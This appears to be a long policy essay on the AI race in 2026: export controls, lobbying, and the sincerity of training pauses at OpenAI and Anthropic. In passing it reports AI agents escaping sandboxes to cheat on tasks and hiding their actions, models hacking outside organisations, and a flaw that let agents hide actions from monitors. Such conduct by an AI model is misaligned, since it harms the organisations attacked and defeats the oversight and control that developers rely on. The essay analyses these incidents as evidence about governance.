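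A slowdown may or may not preserve the leader's position, depending on whom it binds. Suppose a follower is four months behind. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the follower needs eight months to reach the leader's present level, so the leader can sell each model for twice as long before anyone matches it. If the rule binds only the leader, the follower catches up.

In a post in August 2026, Amodei replied that Anthropic prefers limits that slow the very best models but not the companies that are catching up. He noted that SB 53, a Californian law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also rejected the idea that regulation necessarily concentrates power. In his view, AI concentrates power anyway in the companies with the most computing power, and fair institutions can restrain them, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do.

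Exemptions matter because the cost of complying does not shrink in proportion to a company's size. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. The yearly payment is about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate, but it would be 40% for a company with annual revenue of $500 million. A smaller company would need fewer evaluators, but Miller's worry is reasonable for one just above the threshold. Exemptions would also stop protecting open models as they approached the frontier, where Amodei wants somebody to test them. Testing them would serve safety, since users can remove an open model's safeguards, and also Anthropic's commercial interests, since open models undercut its prices, so we can't infer his motive from the proposal.

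Knowing who controls the evaluators would be more revealing. Karpf expects independent evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic employees to end up applying for jobs there, and he compares the arrangement to Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The American Conservative adds that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. METR has nevertheless publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. A company seeking influence would gain less from government evaluators whose access it could not withdraw, so its reaction to that idea is better evidence of its motives than its support for evaluators in general. Amodei's proposals of 30 November go some way towards that idea. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario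 Amodei* (2026), they would let the government block training as well as release, though the article still describes them as a bid for control.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, proposed a simpler test of sincerity in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told Amodei and Altman that their two companies are the frontier and can slow down without anyone's permission. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that they were seeking regulatory capture or playing election-season politics. But even a sincere company in a trust dilemma races if it expects its rivals to, so a failure to slow down would not prove insincerity. Sacks also said that slowing down would be good business, because a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to enormous liability and customers prefer predictable models. If he is right, slowing down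 would not prove sincerity either. The only good evidence of sincerity is a sacrifice that the company does not recover through sales or reduced liability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic has often made such sacrifices, giving up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

Karpf's evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. According to CzechCrunch's *Je reálné zpomalení AI?*, OpenAI delayed its sale by a few months, saying the time was too sensitive. But Mowshowitz had already written in *AI #175* in July that weak demand might postpone it. The timing of a share sale is therefore poor evidence of how worried a company is.

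In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even firms that care only about profit prefer to slow down once the hazard is high enough. Karpf (2026) therefore overstates the conflict in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* by saying that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. The more likely problem is that firms stop wanting more safety well before society does.

Another accusation is that the warnings are advertising. In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long called this "doom marketing". *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review that disputes the claim that AI's risks are invented, describes the writer Cory Doctorow as also cynical about the AI safety movement. A company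 that wanted only publicity could get it from warnings alone and would gain nothing by supporting enforceable limits.

The accusers have interests too. Horowitz's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups, and its founders' *The Little Tech Agenda* calls bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a hostile survey of the firm's investments, reports that the firm has since helped launch a $100 million political fund and successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws. These interests do not make the arguments of either Andreessen Horowitz or Anthropic wrong.

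### Restraint for the rival only

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tighter controls to widen the American lead in AI from at least several months now to 12 to 24 months by 2028. It cites an analysis that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It says Chinese companies keep up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, and training their own models on the answers of American models (distillation).

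Anthropic's safety argument is that a close race would discourage companies from testing models carefully and governments from regulating them. It also points out that only three of China's 13 leading AI developers had published any safety evaluations as of last year. Roussel and colleagues' model supports part of this argument. With the earlier settings (W = 1 and σ = 0.1), doubling the frontrunner's lead changes the situation as follows:

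| | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner holds back even if the laggard races | if C is above 1.35 | always |
| Laggard holds back if the frontrunner does | if C is above 3.56 | if C is above 4.09 |
| Chance of a loss of control if only the laggard races | 5.7% | 1.1% |

A larger lead makes it much easier for the frontrunner to hold back and less dangerous if the laggard races. But it makes the laggard slightly harder to persuade to hold back, because it would then have almost no chance of winning and has little to lose by racing.

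The model treats each country as a single actor, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the race to AGI as one between companies that are mostly American. Even with a two-year lead over China, Anthropic could not safely slow down if OpenAI were level with it. The controls therefore make restraint possible only if something also restrains the American companies.

Anthropic would profit from the controls even if nobody in America slowed down. Its revenue depends on its newest models, and many of the open models close behind them are Chinese. If Chinese developers were a year or more behind, Anthropic could sell each model for longer before a cheap substitute appeared. Nvidia's view of the controls, like Anthropic's, matches what it sells. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the chipmaker calls the controls misguided and argues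 that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

*GPS-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulation where AI agents played 13 governments, companies and other groups affected by the controls. Chipmakers and AI developers in both countries wanted to adjust the controls, while the agents playing China's government and Taiwan wanted to keep them. China's government used them to justify self-reliance, and Taiwan benefited from remaining indispensable. This is weak evidence because the researchers had told each agent what its actor wanted, but it suggests that a government can find a use for restrictions that hurt its own companies.

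Paul Triolo made the broader case against the controls in 2025, before Anthropic published its paper. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, he argues that they have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, prevented an international safety regime that China would join, and made conflict over Taiwan more likely. He recalls that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* also warns that a cornered China might look for leverage in the Taiwan Strait. If the controls raise the risk of war, the figures in the table overstate their benefit, because the model doesn't include war.

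Whether the controls work is also disputed. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that they raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese developers, but that China still innovated, for example with models that need less computing power. Anthropic answers that finding better algorithms also takes computing power, and that executives at leading Chinese companies name the shortage of chips as a main constraint. It adds that the people in China who call the controls futile are mainly officials and state media, who have a reason to discourage such controls.

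The Chinese government treated the September call for a slowdown as another way to hold China back. CzechCrunch reports that the foreign ministry compared it to Cold War practices and accused American business leaders of wanting the upper hand. Amodei's plan gave the ministry some grounds for suspicion, since he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The Chinese government may also see little difference between American companies and the American state. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as a sign of American state power.

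Even a Chinese government that sincerely feared superintelligence might reject these terms, because it would have to slow down and accept a permanent disadvantage. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an equal agreement. An American offer to relax some controls in return for restraint that inspectors could verify would reveal much more about both governments. If the United States would not make that offer on any terms, it probably values its lead more than joint restraint.

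### China as an argument against restraint at home

Companies also cite China as a reason not to restrain them. Transformer's article, by one of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, traces the practice to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, using it to argue for measures including faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that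 this was just a sales pitch.

Transformer discloses its own interest, saying that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), has close links with Anthropic.

A company can change a government's policy by changing what the government believes about a rival country. Under the final payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's paper, a government should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that China will too. If lobbying lowers its estimate from 50% to 20%, racing becomes the better choice. The government then believes that racing is in the national interest, even though neither its values nor China's behavior has changed.

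*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines how such beliefs spread through Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. An IBM executive asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses instead of the technology itself, and Altman connected American values with unrestricted development by talking about small businesses. One participant warned against adopting regulations that China already had. But if China regulates its own developers, American regulation would not necessarily give China an advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that by 2025 senators of both parties were saying America had to beat China, and concludes that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulating AI.

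It is harder to show that companies gave politicians this idea. Officials had their own reasons to fear China, and some of them use the race to increase their own power. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) finds that the Trump administration has asserted influence over the whole AI industry, from chips to applications, mainly in the name of beating China. Many companies would not have asked for that influence.

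The best sign that self-interest shapes the argument about falling behind China is how selectively companies apply it. If falling behind would be a disaster, an AI company should also accept expensive protection against the theft of its models, and a chipmaker should accept limits on its sales to Chinese customers. A company that mentions China only when a rule would cost it money probably cares more about avoiding the rule than about China. The danger from China could still be real, so a government needs its own information about what China is doing.

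### Company against state

A government and a company can both want an intelligence explosion yet fight over who controls it. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* finds no settled balance of power between AI companies and the U.S. government. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk even while Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran.

In June 2026, the government showed how much power it already has. According to Coinlive, Anthropic said an export-control directive required it to suspend foreign access to its newest models. Mowshowitz writes that the government has set a precedent that it can order models offline with 90 minutes' notice, in this case because of a misunderstanding. Access returned after a few weeks. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* reports that the National Security Agency was itself finding the models useful.

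Measures like this restrict access to AI but don't slow the development of the next model. A government that wanted to prevent an intelligence explosion would limit what companies do internally, including their work for the government. If it restricts only the public and foreigners, it may simply want to keep the most powerful systems for itself.

Companies have reason to fear that the government will take what they build. In July, OpenAI discussed giving away 5% of the company, which Mowshowitz called "tribute". Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue for public ownership because market incentives co-opted founders who had promised to put humanity first. Public ownership would remove the shareholders' interest in racing, but the state would still have an interest in racing.

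The threat of nationalisation could make a company more careful or less. In the last section's example, a company worth $1 trillion would accept up to a 5% risk of ruin for a gain of $50 billion. If it expected the government to take half the gain, its limit would fall to 2.5%. But if the government also promised a rescue that halved what the company could lose, the limit would return to 5%. A company might also hurry to make itself indispensable before the government acted.

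The public has most to fear from a bargain in which the government protects a few companies from competition and gets control of their systems in return. Marc Andreessen, an investor who would have lost out under such a plan, claims that Biden administration officials described one to him, with two or three big companies in a "government cocoon". PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) repeats his account. Jack Clark of Anthropic has warned of a similar result by a different route. In a passage that Boucher quotes, he expects companies by default to capture their regulators and quietly take over the governance of AI.

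In either case, the public would have no say in the risk it bears. Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, with only financial and physical constraints, and notes growing public unease. To judge whether an arrangement between a company and a state serves the public, it helps to ask whether it binds both of them and whether outsiders can see what happens inside them.

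### Different interests inside each actor

Amodei and his co-founders hold shares worth about $21 billion each on average. Becoming 5% richer would hardly change their lives, so they have less to gain from a gamble than a company that maximises its value. But founders may also want to build superintelligence themselves. Amodei writes that he entered the field to speed up treatments for diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. People who are ill or old lose more by waiting for such treatments.

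A shareholder who owns only one company wants it to beat its rivals, but one who owns several gains nothing when they take customers from each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, someone who owned both firms equally would want both to slow down at any hazard above 5% a year, but firms deciding separately could keep racing at hazards of up to 15%. Large funds that hold the whole industry should therefore favour joint restraint. A trader who plans to sell within months has little reason to care about a disaster that is probably years away.

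Employees often own shares too, and they know more than outside investors about the risks. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that people building these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* mentions that Coxon later pledged to donate his equity. An employee can believe the company should slow down and still stay, because one resignation hardly changes the risk and the person who resigns gives up a great deal. Companies face the same problem within the industry.

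Officials bring the views and interests of their earlier careers into government. Transformer reports that Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, and that two other Trump appointees came from Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI, which sells AI services to the military. Under Biden, some of the people behind the chip controls had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded. This can matter even without corruption, because people tend to see the national interest much as their former colleagues do.

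Elected leaders have to please donors and voters, and they want credit for themselves. According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. A leader normally has little personal reason to choose restraint, because a slowdown hurts investment immediately and nobody sees the disaster it prevented. The incentive is even weaker when the danger is decades away, since the leader will have left office by then. But if Clark is right that fully automated AI research will probably arrive by the end of 2028, it would arrive before Trump's term ends, and voters would know to blame him if it went badly.

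## Checking the answer against what companies have done

In the models, a company that cares only about profit slows down once the danger to its own business outweighs the growth it gives up. Several leading companies slowed some part of their work in 2026, so the theory can now be compared with some actual conduct. The more a company gave up by slowing down, the harder it is to dismiss the slowdown as publicity. A slowdown also counts for more if rivals carried on, because the company then gave up part of its competitive position as well as time. It counts for less if it followed a public accident, because the company may only have been restoring its reputation or repairing its computers.

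Whether a company's leaders sincerely care about safety is a separate question, though, from whether slowing down is in the company's interest. A long, expensive slowdown would be good evidence that they care about safety for its own sake, if no accident prompted it and nobody else slowed down too. A short stop to fix a security hole is poor evidence of that, but better evidence that stopping was in the company's interest.

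### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish policies on the safeguards their models need, and both have loosened those policies. Rodriguez paraphrases a 2025 clause in OpenAI's policy as letting the company cut corners if someone else does. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause.

A profit-seeking company would promise to hold back regardless of what its rivals do only if it thought the danger was very high, above the upper cutoff in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The two companies loosened their promises, which suggests that they did not think the danger was that high, or did not want to commit to acting on it. This fits a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma equally well. OpenAI's clause also gives the least careful company a good deal of influence, because if every company adopted it, one careless release would allow them all to relax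 their standards.

In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic thought a pause by one company would be easier to arrange but would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going. The same week, OpenAI said that the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Either position would allow the company to continue until somebody else acted. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, did not think Anthropic's call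 was genuine.

A short pause would not need other countries to take part. Anthropic itself estimates that the United States leads China by several months or more, so the American companies could all have stopped for a few weeks and still been ahead. They did not arrange such a pause, which suggests that their rivalry with one another was a bigger obstacle than competition with China.

Written policies may also be a poor guide to what a company does. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California law and kept its own policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that a company can submit one document for the law and follow another.

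### OpenAI's pauses

The table shows the main things that OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026:

| | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Release of its Mythos model | About four months | Research and other sales |
| OpenAI, August | Part of its frontier training | Two weeks or more | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training | Several weeks | Other training |
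| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Security testing |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Training, from 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and some releases |

OpenAI's pauses followed the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment to cheat on their tasks and hid what they were doing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible.

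*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, describes a two-week stop to the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, even though, according to Rodriguez, the model's testers said they could not tell whether it was safe. She calls the pause expensive and admirable. The pause gave OpenAI time to tighten its security but did not settle whether the model was safe to release.

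The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it restarted both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. This pause bears more directly on an intelligence explosion than the August one, because it also stopped the company's strongest systems from helping with research. OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If all of that work had stopped, OpenAI would have lost three-quarters of its research output for 11 days, which equals about eight days of its normal output. The real loss was probably smaller, since older models could do some of the work.

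OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to fix these flaws. By then it had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

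But OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A rival that had stopped in response would have kept waiting for those 22 days, twice as long as the pause itself. In the earlier examples from Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing could survive six months or more of hidden progress, so a three-week delay would not ruin an agreement. But nothing required OpenAI to disclose the restart that soon.

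On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU. This may have been OpenAI's most expensive decision, because it had already paid to build the model and gave up any revenue from it. But a model that exceeds its instructions could damage customers' systems, so withholding it may also have been the better commercial choice.

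Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about two days into OpenAI's second pause. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that this was also ten days after Amodei had called for a slowdown. Anthropic must have trained the model before the pause, so the release does not prove that it ignored the pause. The release does show either that Anthropic was unwilling to hold back a finished product while its rival was stopped, or that it had no time to reconsider.

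### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's longest delay was in releasing Mythos. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up a good part of a lead of several months. This delay does better on the test than anything else in the table because it was long, apparently lost Anthropic some of its lead, and began well before the Hugging Face incident. It also began in the same month that Anthropic withdrew its unconditional pledge to pause, so anyone judging the company by its policy alone would have expected no delay.

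The only evidence for the size of the sacrifice, though, is Amodei's own account, which he gave months later while defending the company's record. Holding back a release also does little to slow an intelligence explosion. Anthropic could withhold a model from customers and still use it for research, and the acceleration that METR measured there depended partly on models the public has never used. Keeping a model private can even help a company compete, because rivals cannot train their own models on its answers.

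Anthropic's August measures were closer to damage control. On 30 July, it announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. It said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

In the best-documented delay, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft and to improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

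This was separate from Anthropic's pause in releasing models, although some headlines described it as a pause in releasing the company's latest model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because it first wanted to improve its classifiers, which are systems that detect attempts at misuse. Anthropic had limited its employees' use of another model while it tested that model. The pause in releases was not complete, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

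Amodei's other voluntary steps change how the company works:

- Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and began moving more than 100 others. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the first group will stay there indefinitely and that the second includes several senior leaders.
- It now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computers with tightly restricted access, and it is revising its training data and environments to improve alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).
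- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and is replacing some outside software with its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.
- It gave evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls employee-like access.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research intended to make future models more capable. Safety and security research can go ahead at once if the model is safe to use internally.

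Moving staff is probably a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than it looks. The hundred or more people changing jobs are only about 2% of its employees, but they come from the teams that build its models, and the company cannot quickly replace senior researchers. Many of the security measures would have been worth paying for anyway, because a competitor that stole its model weights would get years of work for almost nothing.

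The 14-day rule is the only one of these steps that directly restricts recursive self-improvement. If a generation of models takes three months, the wait lengthens it by at most 15%, and by less in practice because researchers can keep using older models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A 60-day wait could lengthen the same generation by two-thirds, and a 90-day wait could double it. If automation shortened a generation to two weeks, Anthropic's 14-day rule could also double it. The rule therefore slows Anthropic little now but could slow it a great deal during an explosion, so following it this winter would be weak evidence of what Anthropic would do then.

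Outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic is following the rule. The company decides which work counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches finds nothing in the essay about anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log. An embedded evaluator could do both, but Mowshowitz writes that evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, because both companies want to protect their intellectual property.

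### How much six weeks cost

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had been three months ahead, a six-week stop to all its work would have used up nearly half the lead. But smaller-scale research continued, and the work on security and alignment might have been needed later anyway, so Anthropic probably lost less than that.

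Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter. If growth continued at that rate, came entirely from new models, and was all pushed back six weeks by the delay, revenue would be about 16% lower than otherwise, or $2.7 billion less in a quarter like the third. This rough estimate leaves out customers who would switch to a rival, as well as the models that Anthropic went on releasing, which would make up part of the loss. A company with more than $200 billion in hand could easily afford to lose that much once, but not with every new generation of models.

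Anthropic told investors about a delay before it told the public. According to Tech Trenches, its prospectus of 26 October disclosed that it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect the weights. The blogger is hostile to Anthropic but believes it rescheduled something, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. However, nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic also told investors its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less constrained competitors.

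The same prospectus disclosed a delay that Anthropic had chosen alone, which is some evidence against Mowshowitz's reading that Anthropic will pace development only together with the rest of the industry. He may still be right about longer delays, because a company with a lead of a few months can delay alone for six weeks and stay ahead, but not for a year. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus downplayed how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety, which would make sense in a document meant to sell shares.

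Investors did not treat the delay as bad news. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, whereas AI shares had fallen in September after the chief executives called for an industry-wide slowdown. This contrast is weak evidence that the market punishes general slowdowns but not individual ones, because the rise may have had other causes. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic's shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them, and Nolan mentions unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Attentive investors also already knew about the delay from the prospectus. And the company's value had already fallen from $2 trillion on the first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

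OpenAI's decision to postpone its own share offering is also hard to interpret, because Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI first wanted to see how the market received Anthropic.

### What rivals matched

The chief executives who backed a slowdown in September did not commit to any particular speed, since Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress would still seem fast. Employees also called for restraint in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

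Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. He suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His argument has some merit. If companies already hold back dangerous models for their own reasons, a general slowdown would add burdens without benefits. Meta had such a reason, since it had disclosed in August that Muse had hacked another company during a security test. But the argument covers only harm that a company expects to suffer itself, not the much larger losses that everyone else would suffer if an intelligence explosion went wrong.

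Amodei calls his theory of how restraint spreads without an agreement a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear. He also objects that the strategy works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence too.

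The record partly supports Amodei. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, OpenAI did the same, and the agreement that leading companies signed at the White House in September recommended similar steps. However, evaluators are fairly cheap, and neither company has given them everything it promised. The longer delays have not spread in the same way. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay. A Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

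OpenAI published a statement on the same day as Amodei's second essay. As Tech Trenches describes it, the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every leading developer to make the same commitment. The statement included no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. Any company could make the commitment without changing its plans, because a company racing to build superintelligence usually believes it will keep control.

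### Restraint, damage control or marketing

Damage control explains OpenAI's conduct well. Each pause followed an escape and ended when the company thought it had made the necessary repairs. These pauses resemble those in Fudenberg and Koh's model, except that in the model a firm gains nothing by waiting alone while an equally capable rival races. OpenAI did gain from pausing, because agents that attack other organisations can bring it lawsuits, regulation and angry customers whatever Anthropic does. Companies can therefore have an interest in short pauses without any agreement, if the danger comes mainly from their own systems and they suffer from the harm themselves.

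An accident does not always lead to a pause, though. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Gemini had guessed passwords in one case and found them in a public repository in the other two. These attacks were less alarming than the one on Hugging Face, which may be why they had less effect on Google's plans. If so, companies respond to the publicity and expected cost of an accident, and they might not respond at all to a little-publicized warning sign of something much worse.

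The case that Anthropic's warnings were marketing rests largely on timing. Tech Trenches sets the warnings beside the company's product launches and fundraising, and finds that they kept coinciding. Anthropic listed its shares 11 days before Amodei's second essay, and released Opus 5.5 ten days after his first. But Anthropic did so much that autumn that most dates would have looked suspicious. Of the 80 days from 12 September to 30 November, 69 fell within 11 days of the Opus 5.5 launch, the prospectus, the Fable and Mythos launch or the share listing. The essay did contain some effective advertising. Amodei mentioned that Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software, and Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. But Anthropic also postponed a training run and moved its senior researchers, which it would not have needed to do if it only wanted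 attention.

Anthropic was also under pressure from people whose goodwill it needs. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and that more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day of the listing to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Many employees joined for the company's safety mission, so a visible delay could help it keep them. If that was a motive, the November delay was partly self-interested, which would also mean that employees and critics can give a company more reason to show restraint.

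The Mythos delay is harder to explain as damage control or marketing, because it began before the summer's incidents and Anthropic didn't describe what it had lost by waiting until months later. It is the best evidence that a leading company will give up some of its position for safety. But the delay applied to selling a model, whereas an intelligence explosion would depend on how companies use their models internally. Of the measures taken in 2026, only OpenAI's 11-day pause is known to have stopped a company from using its strongest models in research generally, and it came after an escape.

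Every training pause of known length lasted about six weeks or less before the company restarted or planned to restart. That is shorter than the lead of a few months that Amodei considers normal among American companies. The companies have therefore shown that they will pause briefly, and sometimes alone, when doing so won't put them far behind. Amodei has said that he will extend Anthropic's delay if he is not satisfied with the progress, so the company's decision in January will be a harder test if its security work is unfinished and a rival has overtaken it by then.

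## Checking the answer against what governments have done

A government in a trust dilemma would slow down if it were sure that its rival would too, whereas one in a prisoner's dilemma would race anyway. As with companies, what a government has given up is better evidence of which dilemma it is in than official speeches are, because a leader can express concern or confidence without sacrificing anything.

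Trump and Xi both rejected the American technology industry's calls to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by ChinaTechNews. But a government that expected its rival to race would reject such calls in either dilemma, so the refusal does not settle which payoffs the American and Chinese governments have.

### American policy on the pace of AI

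On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He and his administration now call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, so American officials who use the term do not necessarily mean superintelligence in the usual sense.

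The main American measures do not limit how fast a company may improve its models. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that finds it too expensive can stop following it. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies could lead to penalties for past conduct, but these would not limit how fast companies train future models. Trump has also created a "Super Intelligence Force", but it can slow development only if he gives it the power and tells it to, and he has publicly promised the opposite.

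California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind AI companies. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Such laws could slow a company indirectly by exposing embarrassing incidents, since OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that had embarrassed it. But California keeps individual incident reports confidential, which removes most of the embarrassment. A company that meets all the reporting requirements can still automate its research as fast as it likes.

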